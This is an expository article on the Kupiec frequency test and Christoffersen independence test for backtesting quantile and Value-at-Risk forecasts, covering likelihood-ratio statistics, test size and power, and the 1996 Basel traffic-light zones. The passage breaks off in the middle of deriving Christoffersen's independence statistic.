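# The Kupiec and Christoffersen coverage tests for conditional quantile forecasts

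## Quantile forecasts, hits and what makes a forecast valid

The Kupiec and Christoffersen coverage tests are statistical checks on quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value, set in advance, that the outcome should fall beyond with a stated probability. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, tested whether outcomes fall beyond such forecasts as often as they should. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only this frequency, even where the variance of forecast errors changes over time. He added a test of whether the outcomes that fall beyond the forecast cluster in time. Most of the literature comes from bank risk management, but the tests need only a series of forecasts and the outcomes that followed, so they work equally well for shop demand or river levels.

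### From forecasts to zeros and ones

Take a baker who decides each evening how many loaves to bake and accepts running out on one day in twenty. The right number is a quantile of tomorrow's demand: the value that demand will exceed with probability 5%. It depends on what the baker knows. Sixty loaves may be right for a Tuesday and ninety-five for a Saturday, which is why statisticians call it a conditional quantile. Write $Y_t$ for the outcome at date $t$ and $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ for everything known when the forecast goes out. The forecast $q_t$ is the conditional quantile at level $\alpha$ if

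$$\Pr(Y_t > q_t \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}) = \alpha .$$

The quantile level $\alpha$ is the probability that the outcome falls beyond the forecast. In this notation, the textbook 95% quantile of demand has $\alpha$ = 5%.

Because loaves come in whole numbers, there may be no stock level that demand exceeds with probability exactly 5%. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) handles this with a pair of inequalities, which for the upper tail are $\Pr(Y_t > q_t) \le \alpha \le \Pr(Y_t \ge q_t)$. If customers want more than 60 loaves with probability 4%, and 60 or more with probability 7%, then 60 is a correct 5% quantile even though demand exceeds it on only 4% of days. The coverage tests assume that the probability of exceeding the forecast is exactly $\alpha$, so they suit finely graded outcomes, such as sums of money, better than small counts.

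In finance the standard quantile forecast is Value-at-Risk (VaR), a quantile of a portfolio's loss. In an example from Campbell (2005), *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, a bank whose one-day 1% VaR is 10 million dollars should expect to lose more than 10 million dollars on 1% of days. VaR changes with markets and the bank's holdings. Regulators set part of a bank's capital requirement from its reported VaR and raise the requirement when losses exceed VaR too often.

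To check past forecasts against outcomes (a backtest), the tester codes each date as 1 if the outcome fell beyond the forecast and 0 if it did not. A 1 is a hit; much of the literature says violation, exception or exceedance. For the baker, assuming the shop notes down the customers it turns away, a week might look like this:

| Day | Loaves baked (5% quantile forecast) | Loaves wanted | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
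| Tuesday | 60 | 52 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 60 | 63 | 1 |
| Thursday | 62 | 41 | 0 |
| Friday | 75 | 70 | 0 |
| Saturday | 95 | 88 | 0 |

Only the last column enters the tests. A shortfall of three loaves and a shortfall of forty both count as 1.

### Three properties of a hit series

Let $I_t$ be the hit indicator at date $t$. Unconditional coverage means that hits have the right overall frequency:

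$$\Pr(I_t = 1) = \alpha .$$

Independence means that past hits do not help to predict the next one. Campbell requires any two elements of the hit series to be independent, while *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses the stricter condition that nothing in the information set changes the probability of the next hit. Under either definition, the common probability of a hit may differ from $\alpha$.

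Conditional coverage combines the two requirements. The probability of a hit must be $\alpha$ at every date, given the information available beforehand:

$$\Pr(I_t = 1 \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}) = \alpha \quad \text{for every } t .$$

Tsyplakov (2014) points out in *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner* that a forecast can be correct relative to one information set and wrong relative to another. For example, a baker's forecast that ignores public holidays may have the right hit probability given past sales but the wrong one given the calendar. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) classify the common backtests by the information they condition on, which is none for Kupiec's test and the previous hit for Christoffersen's.

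Why should correct forecasts produce independent hits, when demand and market losses are anything but independent from day to day? The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that each forecast looks one step ahead, so that $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ includes all earlier hits, and that conditional coverage holds given $\mathcal F_{t-1}$. Averaging over everything in $\mathcal F_{t-1}$ except the earlier hits cannot change a probability that is always $\alpha$:

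$$\Pr(I_t = 1 \mid I_1,\dots,I_{t-1}) = \mathrm E\big[\Pr(I_t = 1 \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}) \,\big|\, I_1,\dots,I_{t-1}\big] = \alpha .$$

Now take any particular string of zeros and ones $i_1,\dots,i_T$, with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros. Its probability is the product of the step-by-step conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(I_1=i_1,\dots,I_T=i_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(I_t=i_t \mid I_1=i_1,\dots,I_{t-1}=i_{t-1}) = \alpha^{n_1}(1-\alpha)^{n_0} .$$

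That is the probability of the same string under $T$ independent Bernoulli($\alpha$) draws, each equal to 1 with probability $\alpha$. The proof requires no assumptions about the outcomes. Market risk can change over time, and the hits will still be independent as long as the forecasts change with it. The forecasts must be one step ahead, however. If a bank issues a ten-day forecast every day, it issues today's forecast before the outcome of yesterday's is known, and the proof fails.

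If the probability of a hit is always $\alpha$ given everything the forecaster knew, the hits are independent Bernoulli($\alpha$), but the converse does not hold. Campbell treats the two conditions as equivalent, which is too strong. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, state the equivalence for the case where it does hold, when the information set contains only past hits.

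### Right frequency, wrong timing, and the reverse

Two invented series of 25 days show why hit frequency and independence must be checked separately. Both series use forecasts with $\alpha$ = 20%, so the expected number of hits in each is five.

| Series | Hits (1) and non-hits (0), in order |
|---|---|
| Clustered | 00000 00001 11110 00000 00000 |
| Too frequent | 00101 11000 10110 11110 00010 |

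The clustered series has exactly five hits, so a tester who only counts hits will find nothing wrong. But a hit follows four of the five hits and only one of the 19 non-hits that have a successor. The too-frequent series has 12 hits because its forecasts are too low throughout. In this series, a hit follows half of the hits and half of the non-hits that have a successor, so yesterday's result does not help predict today's. The series is too short to establish independence, but it shows no sign of day-to-day dependence.

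Campbell gives a banking example of each fault. A bank that reports its 10% VaR as its 1% VaR may have hits that are completely unpredictable but ten times too frequent. If the hits on a 1% VaR always come in pairs, the chance of a second hit right after the first is 100%, and the bank should have reported a larger VaR for the second day. Campbell considers clustering potentially more dangerous, because a run of large unexpected losses can be harder to survive than a larger number spread over the year.

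Clustered hits count against a forecast only if the forecast was supposed to adapt. A regulator may instead want one fixed figure that losses exceed on 1% of days over many years. That figure is an unconditional quantile, and even a perfect one will have hits that cluster in crises, because volatility clusters. Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, estimated a fixed 1% quantile of daily losses on the S&P 500 share index from the years 2000 to 2007. Losses exceeded it 27 times in 2008, against an expected 2.5. They conclude that testers should hold such forecasts only to the frequency requirement. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) supports this conclusion. Unconditional VaR forecasts from six return models all failed Christoffersen's independence test on a fund that tracks the same index, and the paper attributes the failures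 to volatility clustering in the returns.

A correct fixed quantile can fail even a frequency test more often than the tester intended. When Kiriliouk and Zhou ran Kupiec's test over rolling 250-day windows, it rejected their fixed quantiles in 17% to 18% of windows, whereas correct forecasts should fail in about 5%. They suspect that a year is too short to represent the long run. Clustering adds to the problem because it makes the number of hits vary more from window to window than it would if hits were independent, as the test assumes.

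### What a test result means

Each test starts from the null hypothesis that the forecasts have the property being tested. The tester computes a statistic that grows as the hits depart from what the null hypothesis implies, and then a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. With a 1% VaR and 250 trading days, Campbell reports that four hits give a p-value of about 38% under Kupiec's test, and ten hits give one far below 1%. The 38% means that an accurate model would produce a statistic at least this large in roughly two years out of five, not that the bank's model has a 38% probability of being accurate. Four hits are therefore weak evidence for or against the model.

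The tester rejects the forecasts when the p-value falls below the significance level $\gamma$, the false-alarm rate the tester is willing to accept. A test's size is the rate at which it actually rejects valid forecasts. The size can differ from $\gamma$ because hits come in whole numbers and the usual p-values are approximations meant for long series. In simulations with valid forecasts and $\gamma$ = 5%, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that Christoffersen's joint test rejected too rarely in small samples, especially for $\alpha$ = 1%.

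Power is the probability of rejecting forecasts that are invalid. It depends on how wrong they are and how long the series is. Campbell quotes Kupiec's figures for a bank that reports its 3% VaR as its 1% VaR. The test detects this with probability 65% after a year of daily data and roughly 90% after two years, so about a third of such banks would pass after one year. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that forecasts are valid. They may have passed because there was too little data, which is often a plausible explanation when hits are rare.

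Both tests use a likelihood-ratio (LR) statistic. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. The tester computes it twice, once under the null hypothesis ($L_0$) and once under a freer model whose hit probabilities are the ones that fit the data best ($L_1$), and takes

$$LR = 2\,\ln\frac{L_1}{L_0} .$$

Since the free model includes the null hypothesis as a special case, it always fits at least as well, and LR is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, any improvement in fit is due to chance, and in long series LR follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions that the null hypothesis places on the free model: one for frequency, one for independence, and two for both together.

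*Real-time VaR Calculations for Crypto Derivatives in kdb+/q* (2023) lists the critical values that LR must exceed for rejection with one degree of freedom as 2.706, 3.841 and 6.635 at significance levels of 10%, 5% and 1%. Undoing the logarithm shows that rejection at $\gamma$ = 5% requires the free model to make the observed hits about 6.8 times as probable as the null hypothesis does, and rejection at $\gamma$ = 1% requires about 28 times.

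### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

The quantile level $\alpha$ and the significance level $\gamma$ are both small percentages, often the same ones, and notation does not help. Kiriliouk and Zhou write $\alpha$ for the significance level, while Campbell writes it for the quantile level. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) keeps separate symbols and works an example: with 250 days, a quantile level of 5% and a significance level of 5%, the number of hits should lie between 5.75 and 19.25. The same normal approximation, which is rough for $\alpha$ = 1%, gives the acceptable counts for other combinations:

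| | $\gamma$ = 5% | $\gamma$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 5% (12.5 hits expected) | 6 to 19 | 4 to 21 |
| $\alpha$ = 1% (2.5 hits expected) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 6 |

The rows of the table are for different forecasts, and the columns are for different significance levels $\gamma$, which change only how much evidence the tester requires before rejecting a forecast. For example, a 5% quantile forecast with twenty hits is rejected at $\gamma$ = 5% but not at $\gamma$ = 1%, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

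A test at the 1% significance level rejects fewer valid forecasts than one at the 5% level, but it also lets more invalid forecasts pass. Suppose hits are independent and the true hit probability is 8% instead of the intended 5%. Over 250 days, these forecasts pass about 47% of the time at $\gamma$ = 5% and about 65% of the time at $\gamma$ = 1%.

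## 1995 and 1996: Kupiec's test of how often hits occur

Kupiec's main test uses only the number of forecasts in a backtest, $T$, and the number of hits, $x$. Valid forecasts produce $T\alpha$ hits on average, and the test measures how far $x$ is from that. The acceptable counts given above for a year of data came from a normal approximation. Kupiec used a likelihood ratio instead, and the two methods differ in which forecasts pass when hits are rare.

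### The likelihood ratio for a count of hits

If hits are independent and have the same probability $p$ on every date, any particular string with $x$ hits and $T-x$ non-hits has probability $p^x(1-p)^{T-x}$. This probability depends on the number of hits but not on their order, so the test gives the same result whether or not the hits cluster.

The null hypothesis sets $p=\alpha$. The free model uses whatever $p$ makes the observed string most probable. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

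$$\frac{x}{p}-\frac{T-x}{1-p}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat p=\frac{x}{T},$$

which is simply the observed hit rate. Putting both values of $p$ into $LR = 2\ln(L_1/L_0)$ yields Kupiec's statistic, where "uc" stands for unconditional coverage:

$$LR_{uc}=2\ln\frac{\hat p^{\,x}(1-\hat p)^{T-x}}{\alpha^{x}(1-\alpha)^{T-x}}
=2\left[x\ln\frac{x}{T\alpha}+(T-x)\ln\frac{T-x}{T(1-\alpha)}\right].$$

The first term compares the observed number of hits with the expected number, and the second does the same for non-hits. The statistic is zero when $x$ equals $T\alpha$ and grows as $x$ moves away in either direction. Using the probability of the count $x$ instead of the probability of a particular sequence of hits and non-hits gives the same formula, because the number of possible orderings multiplies both likelihoods in the ratio and cancels.

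To see where the chi-squared distribution comes from, write $d=x-T\alpha$ for the surplus of hits and expand the logarithms:

$$LR_{uc}\approx\frac{d^2}{T\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\frac{d^3}{3}\left[\frac{1}{(T\alpha)^2}-\frac{1}{(T(1-\alpha))^2}\right].$$

The first term is the square of the standardised hit count. In a long series the standardised count is approximately standard normal, so its square approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This gives the critical values stated earlier, 3.84 at $\gamma$ = 5% and 6.63 at $\gamma$ = 1%.

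The second term is negligible when the expected number of hits is large, but it matters a good deal when only two or three are expected. It lowers the statistic when there are too many hits and raises it when there are too few. The likelihood ratio test is therefore less likely than the normal approximation to reject forecasts that are too low, and more likely to reject forecasts that are too cautious.

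### One year of 1% forecasts

A bank with a 1% VaR and 250 trading days should expect 2.5 hits. If it has seven, the calculation is

$$LR_{uc}=2\left[7\ln\frac{7}{2.5}+243\ln\frac{243}{247.5}\right]=2\,(7.207-4.459)=5.50,$$

which leads to rejection at $\gamma$ = 5% but not at $\gamma$ = 1%. The table gives the result for every count up to eight. The second column holds the binomial probability of each count when the forecasts are valid and hits are independent.

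| Hits in 250 days | Probability if valid | $LR_{uc}$ | p-value | $\gamma$ = 5% | $\gamma$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 5.03 | 2.5% | reject | pass |
| 1 | 20.5% | 1.18 | 27.8% | pass | pass |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.11 | 74.2% | pass | pass |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 75.8% | pass | pass |
| 4 | 13.4% | 0.77 | 38.0% | pass | pass |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.96 | 16.2% | pass | pass |
| 6 | 2.7% | 3.56 | 5.9% | pass | pass |
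| 7 | 1.0% | 5.50 | 1.9% | reject | pass |
| 8 | 0.3% | 7.73 | 0.5% | reject | reject |

One to six hits pass at $\gamma$ = 5%, and zero to seven pass at $\gamma$ = 1%. The test's true size is the total probability of the rejected counts when the forecasts are valid. At $\gamma$ = 5% this is 8.1% for zero hits plus 1.4% for seven or more, or about 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. At $\gamma$ = 1% the test rejects only counts of eight or more, so its true size is about 0.4%, less than half the intended rate.

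A tester who moves from $\gamma$ = 5% to $\gamma$ = 1% therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of more than twenty, rather than the intended five. Most of the drop comes from one outcome, a year without hits.

### What to do with zero hits

With $x=0$ the formula contains $0\ln 0$, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Campbell therefore describes the statistic as undefined in this case, and warns that a year without hits is not a remote possibility. The usual remedy is to set $0\ln 0=0$. This is more than a convenience, because $x\ln x$ really does approach zero as $x$ approaches zero. Kaszyński, Kamiński and Pankratz (2020), in *Assessment of the size of VaR backtests for small samples*, take the same limit and obtain

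$$LR_{uc}(x=0)=-2T\ln(1-\alpha),$$

which is 5.03 for 250 days and $\alpha$ = 1%.

Not everyone applies the limit formula when there are zero hits. The thesis *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* reprints Kupiec's own table of acceptable counts for $\gamma$ = 5%. For a 1% VaR and 255 days, the table accepts any count below seven, including zero, although the limit formula gives 5.13 and hence a rejection. Over 250 days, valid forecasts fail 9.5% of the time if the tester rejects zero hits and 1.4% if the tester accepts them. Anyone comparing published results from "Kupiec's test at the 5% level" should check which rule the software applied.

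Even with the limit formula, the test result for a series with zero hits changes abruptly with the length of the series. At $\gamma$ = 5%, a 1% VaR forecast with no hits passes after 191 days and fails after 192. Valid forecasts have no hits in 192 days about 14.5% of the time, so the extra day raises the false-alarm rate by about 14 percentage points. Adjusting the chi-squared critical value cannot remove this kind of jump, because hits come in whole numbers and only a few values of the statistic are likely to occur.

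Kaszyński and colleagues looked at the problem across all significance levels. When forecasts are valid, a test's p-values should be spread evenly between zero and one. They compared the p-values of many backtests with this even spread and found that Kupiec's frequency test and Christoffersen's joint test, both very popular in banks, deviated markedly from it in small samples. Tests that use the time between hits did better, since a waiting time has many more possible values than a count.

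A tester can also avoid the likelihood ratio. One alternative is the standardised hit count,

$$z=\frac{x-T\alpha}{\sqrt{T\alpha(1-\alpha)}},$$

which the tester compares with the normal distribution. It has a value at zero hits (–1.59 in the example) because the denominator uses the hypothetical rate $\alpha$. With the observed hit rate there instead, the denominator would be zero as well.

The other alternative, the exact binomial test, calculates the probability of a count at least as extreme as the observed one, without a long-series approximation. A common two-sided version doubles the smaller tail probability. The probability of six or more hits is 4.1%, which doubles to 8.2%, so a count of six passes at $\gamma$ = 5%. The probability of seven or more is 1.4%, which doubles to 2.7% before rounding, so a count of seven fails.

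| 250 days, $\alpha$ = 1% | Rejected counts at $\gamma$ = 5% | True size | Rejected counts at $\gamma$ = 1% | True size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $LR_{uc}$ with chi-squared critical values | 0, or 7 and more | 9.5% | 8 and more | 0.4% |
| $z$-test | 6 and more | 4.1% | 7 and more | 1.4% |
| Exact binomial, doubled tail | 7 and more | 1.4% | 8 and more | 0.4% |

The exact test's false rejection rate never exceeds the significance level but is often far below it. The $z$-test comes closest to the intended rates here, but as much by chance as by merit, because its rejection rate depends on where the critical value falls among the possible hit counts.

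The exact test and the $z$-test raise fewer false alarms than $LR_{uc}$, but in 250 days neither can reject a 1% forecast for being too cautious, because even zero hits pass. A series without hits must last 368 days before the exact test can reject it, and 381 days for the $z$-test. Suppose a bank's VaR is so large that losses exceed it on only 0.5% of days. The probability of a year without a hit is then 29%, and in those years $LR_{uc}$ rejects the forecast at $\gamma$ = 5%. This extra power may justify the false alarms for a baker, who throws away unsold bread when forecasts are too high, but probably not for a supervisor worried about bank failures.

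### How often the test catches bad forecasts

For a bank with a hit rate of 3% instead of 1%, Kupiec puts the power of his test at 65% after one year and about 90% after two. These figures depend on how many hits it takes for the test to reject, which Campbell gives as eight in a year of 255 days.

The 65% figure corresponds to a threshold of seven hits. With a true hit probability of 3%, the probability of seven or more hits in 255 days is 64.5%, and the probability of eight or more is 49.9%. Kupiec's acceptable counts, as reprinted in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, also support a threshold of seven, since they end at six for 255 days. For 510 days they end at ten, and the probability of eleven or more hits is 89.9%, which matches the second figure.

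A table of binomial probabilities in the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) allows another check. The Committee sets international standards for bank regulation, and its table covers 250 days and independent hits. At a threshold of seven, 37.5% of forecasts with 3% hits escape, so the test catches 62.5%. Subtracting the other escape rates from 100% in the same way gives the chance of catching forecasts of varying badness:

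| Reject at | True rate 1% (valid) | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more hits | 10.8% | 56.1% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| 7 or more hits | 1.4% | 23.6% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 8 or more hits | 0.4% | 13.1% | 47.6% | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| 10 or more hits | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 54.5% | 80.5% |

The rows for seven and eight hits are the upper thresholds of Kupiec's test at $\gamma$ = 5% and $\gamma$ = 1%. When forecasts have twice the intended hit rate, the test fails to reject them about three times in four at $\gamma$ = 5% and seven times in eight at $\gamma$ = 1%.

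When the errors are smaller, the test can reject inaccurate forecasts less often than valid ones. If the true hit rate is 1.2%, the probability of seven or more hits rises to 3.3%, but the probability of zero hits falls by more, to 4.9%. At $\gamma$ = 5% the test then rejects 8.2% of the time, which is less often than it rejects valid forecasts. At a true rate of 1.5% the rejection rate is still only about 10.8%.

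A small error in the hit rate can correspond to a large error in the forecast. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 3% quantile lies 1.88 standard deviations from the mean and the 1% quantile 2.33. Campbell calculates that a bank reporting the 3% quantile in place of the 1% quantile would hold about 20% too little capital. If losses follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, where extreme losses are more common, the shortfall is 27%.

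Real models are rarely wrong by a fixed hit rate, and simulations give less tidy results. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, generated returns with volatility that changed daily, issued 1% VaR forecasts from seven wrong models, and applied $LR_{uc}$ to 250 days at a time. He took critical values from the statistic's small-sample distribution instead of the chi-squared one, for a 5% false alarm rate. The test's rejection rates ranged from 21% to 52% for three models that assumed constant volatility, and the rate was 23% for historical simulation, which estimates VaR directly from the past 500 returns.

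Two models that estimated volatility from a weighted average of past squared returns failed Kupiec's test in only 5% and 10% of Lopez's runs. The 5% rate is no higher than the rate at which the test is meant to reject a correct model. This may not be a serious weakness, since Lopez notes that the models' volatility estimates stayed close to the true values.

The test had its highest power, 82%, against a model that had the right volatility dynamics but assumed a t distribution with six degrees of freedom when the true distribution was normal. The model's VaR was too large. If Lopez did not rescale the t distribution, losses would exceed the VaR on only about 0.08% of days, and about 81% of years would have no hits. Almost all of the test's power against this model must then come from rejecting years with zero hits.

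Lopez also describes $LR_{uc}$ as uniformly most powerful, which would mean that no test of the same size is more likely to reject an incorrect forecast, whatever the true hit rate. This overstates the power of a two-sided test. A one-sided test of the same size that rejects only high hit counts detects more forecasts with too many hits, because all of its false rejections can come from high counts.

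With more data, the test can detect smaller errors in the hit rate. For a 1% VaR at $\gamma$ = 5%, Kupiec's acceptable counts run up to 6 in 255 days, 10 in 510 and 16 in 1,000, so the highest hit rate that passes falls from 2.4% to 2.0% and then 1.6%. But a bank that waits four years for a result may have replaced its model by then. *Validating Backtests of Risk Measures* (Cotter and Zhong, 2007) reports Kupiec's conclusion that neither a bank nor its supervisor seems able to verify loss estimates reliably with standard statistical techniques. The numbers above support this for 1% forecasts and a year of data, although they also show that large errors are easier to detect, since a forecast with five times the intended hits rarely passes a test on a year of data.

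### Waiting for the first hit

Kupiec proposed a second test for a tester who doesn't want to wait for a full year of data. It uses only the day $v$ on which the first hit occurs. If hits are independent with probability $p$, then the first $v-1$ days bring no hit and day $v$ brings one, which has probability $p(1-p)^{v-1}$. The value of $p$ that makes this most likely is $1/v$. The likelihood ratio is therefore

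$$LR_{first}=2\ln\frac{\frac1v\left(1-\frac1v\right)^{v-1}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)^{v-1}},$$

and the tester again compares it with the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

For a 1% VaR at $\gamma$ = 5%, the test rejects if the first hit comes in the first six days or after day 438. A valid forecast has its first hit on day 100 on average, but the test still passes a forecast whose first hit comes on day 7. Forecasts with hits on 3% of days are rejected only about 17% of the time. These rejections come from hits within the first six days, since a hit-free run of 438 days is practically impossible. Even forecasts with hits on 10% of days, ten times the intended rate, pass more than half the time.

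The test is weak because it ignores nearly all the data. Waiting times vary so much, even when the hit probability is fixed, that a single one provides little information about that probability. The problem is worse at larger quantile levels. *Measuring Traded Market Risk*, a 1997 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, points out that with $\alpha$ = 5% a hit on day 2 still passes, while on day 1 the formula contains the logarithm of zero. Unless the tester uses the limit there too, no early hit can lead to rejection.

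The same paper applied both of Kupiec's tests to five trading portfolios of an Australian bank from January 1992 to February 1995. Its reported statistics correspond to a quantile level of 0.5%. At that level, the first-hit test with $\gamma$ = 5% accepts a first hit on any day from 12 to 878.

| Portfolio | First hit | First-hit test | Hits / days | $LR_{uc}$ | Frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
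| A | day 4 | reject | 5 / 653 | 0.8 | pass |
| B | day 5 | reject | 27 / 673 | 66.0 | reject |
| C | day 203 | pass | 3 / 669 | 0.0 | pass |
| D | day 28 | pass | 31 / 631 | 87.2 | reject |
| E | day 88 | pass | 36 / 692 | 105.1 | reject |

For three of the five portfolios, testing only the time to the first hit gave the opposite result from testing the full record. Portfolio A failed the first-hit test because it had an early hit, but it had very few more and passed on the full record. Portfolios D and E passed the first-hit test despite hit rates of about 5%, ten times what they should have been.

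*Measuring Traded Market Risk* recommends instead restarting the test's clock after every hit. Used this way, the test rejected portfolio D after two hits and portfolio E after four, so repeated use can give an early warning to a risk manager who watches the model daily. But each restart also creates another chance of a false alarm, and portfolio A had three rejections from five hits even though its overall hit frequency was unremarkable.

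Kaszyński and colleagues rank the first-hit test among the best of those they examined, but they studied only size. The test's p-values behave well for valid forecasts because the waiting time can take hundreds of values. However, a test can have excellent size and hardly any power. For example, a test that rejects at random 5% of the time has perfect size at the 5% level, but it rejects bad forecasts no more often than valid ones.

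### The Basel zones of 1996

Regulators faced the power problem in practice when they began to let banks calculate capital requirements from their own VaR models. The requirement was a multiple of reported VaR, which gave banks an incentive to report a low figure. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision made the multiple depend on a backtest. Every quarter, a bank would count the hits on its one-day 1% VaR over the last twelve months, about 250 trading days, and the count would place it in one of three zones.

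| Zone | Hits in 250 days | Multiplier on VaR | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | None |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75, 3.85 | Raise the multiplier unless the bank can justify its model |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | Raise the multiplier and require work on the model |

The Committee considered a single pass mark but rejected it because no threshold keeps both error rates low, as the power table above shows. With a threshold of five hits, 10.8% of valid forecasts fail, yet 44% of forecasts with twice the intended hit rate pass. Raising the threshold to seven cuts the false alarms to 1.4% but lets 76% of those bad forecasts pass. Three zones let the supervisor allow for the overlap between the hit counts of valid and bad forecasts, though they don't remove it. A count in the yellow zone prompts an inquiry, and only a count in the red zone is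 nearly conclusive.

A bank leaves the green zone only if it has too many hits. A year without hits is green, whereas Kupiec's test rejects the bank's VaR model at $\gamma$ = 5%. A bank that overstates its VaR holds more capital than it needs, which costs its shareholders money but does not threaten its depositors.

The boundaries come from cumulative binomial probabilities for a valid forecast. The yellow zone begins at the lowest hit count at which the probability of that many hits or fewer reaches 95%, and the red zone begins at the lowest count at which it reaches 99.99%. The probability of five or fewer hits is 95.88%, so the yellow zone begins at five.

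Under this definition, an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in any given year, because the probability of four or fewer hits is 89.22%. The Basle Committee gave the 10.8% in its own table. *Measuring Traded Market Risk* wrongly puts the chance of more than four hits at 5%. The 95.88% is the probability of five or fewer hits, and a year with exactly five is already yellow.

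The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring the capital requirement back to where a correct 1% VaR would have put it. Five hits in 250 days suggest that the bank is really reporting a 2% quantile. Under a normal distribution the 1% quantile is about 1.14 times as large, and 14% of the basic multiplier of three is roughly 0.40. The Committee acknowledged that fat-tailed losses would call for more and took them into account when choosing the steps. (Campbell gives a simpler formula that adds 0.2 for each hit beyond four. It yields 3.2 for five hits, less than the 1996 table requires.)

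In the yellow zone, the burden of proof is on the bank. It can try to show that the hits were bad luck, or that they came from trading during the day, which an end-of-day VaR cannot account for. The Committee suggested that the bank backtest separate parts of its portfolio to locate the fault, explain each hit, and run tests at other quantile levels. It also wanted supervisors to treat losses far beyond VaR more seriously than losses just beyond it. It is sensible to use this additional evidence, which a frequency test leaves out, because a count of five to nine hits is weak evidence by itself.

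The Committee designed hit counting for an earlier capital formula. Its 2019 market-risk standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the tail, but banks must still count hits on a one-day 1% VaR over 250 days, with the same zone boundaries and a multiplier running from 1.5 to 2. An individual trading desk with more than 12 hits at $\alpha$ = 1%, or more than 30 at $\alpha$ = 2.5%, must also calculate its capital by the regulator's standard method. These limits are loose, at nearly five times the expected count. National regulators have put the standard into force at different times.

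The main statistical assumption behind the zones' probabilities, as the Basle Committee stated in 1996, is that each day's result is independent of every other day's. The Committee explained that this assumption might fail after a sudden change in the markets, when volatility can rise faster than a bank updates its model and ten hits may arrive within weeks for a single reason. It allowed supervisors to respond differently in such a case by requiring the bank to update its model as quickly as possible, but only under "the most extraordinary circumstances".

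## 1998: Christoffersen's test of whether hits cluster

Kupiec's frequency test and the Basel zones both assume that a hit today does not change the probability of a hit tomorrow. Christoffersen devised a test of that assumption. He was writing about interval forecasts, which give a lower and an upper limit for the outcome, and he objected to checking only their average coverage because the variance of forecast errors changes over time.

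An interval forecast can miss at the right rate on average but have the wrong miss probability every day. Suppose daily changes in an exchange rate follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5% on half of all days and 1% on the other half. A forecaster who ignores this difference and always gives an interval of ±1.31% will miss on about 10% of days. With enough data, a frequency test will confirm that this is a correct 90% interval, but the interval misses on only 0.9% of calm days and on 19% of turbulent ones.

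If turbulent days come in long spells, nearly all the misses happen in those spells, so the probability of a miss is about 18% on the day after a miss, compared with 9% after a day without one. Christoffersen's independence test compares these two rates, so a tester can detect the fault in the forecasts without knowing anything about volatility. Christoffersen demonstrated his method on daily exchange rates of major currencies against the US dollar, using forecasting procedures that risk managers recommended at the time.

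### Counting what follows a hit

The test sorts every pair of consecutive days into one of four groups. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times that a day with hit indicator $i$ came immediately before a day with hit indicator $j$. The clustered series of 25 days from the first section, which has all five of its hits in a row, gives these counts:

| | No hit next day | Hit next day |
|---|---|---|
| After a non-hit | $n_{00}$ = 18 | $n_{01}$ = 1 |
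| After a hit | $n_{10}$ = 1 | $n_{11}$ = 4 |

The counts add up to 24, one fewer than the number of days, because the first day has no predecessor.

Kupiec's free model had a single hit probability. Christoffersen's has two, $\pi_{01}$ for the day after a non-hit and $\pi_{11}$ for the day after a hit. Statisticians call such a model a first-order Markov chain, meaning that only the most recent state affects what comes next. Once the first day is given, each later day contributes one factor to the probability of the whole series. The likelihood is therefore

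$$L(\pi_{01},\pi_{11})=\underbrace{\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}}_{\text{days after a non-hit}}\times\underbrace{\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}}_{\text{days after a hit}} .$$

The two probabilities appear in separate factors, so the tester can maximise over each one alone. As with Kupiec's test, the best-fitting values are the observed rates:

$$\hat\pi_{01}=\frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}},\qquad \hat\pi_{11}=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{10}+n_{11}} .$$

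In the clustered series they are 1/19, or 5%, and 4/5, or 80%.

### From two hit rates to a test

Under independence the two probabilities are equal, but their common value may be anything. The best-fitting common value is the overall hit rate from the second day onwards,

$$\hat\pi=\frac{n_{01}+n_{11}}{n_{00}+n_{01}+n_{10}+n_{11}} .$$

The independence statistic compares the fit of the two models:

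$$LR_{ind}=2\ln\frac{L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11})}{L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)} .$$

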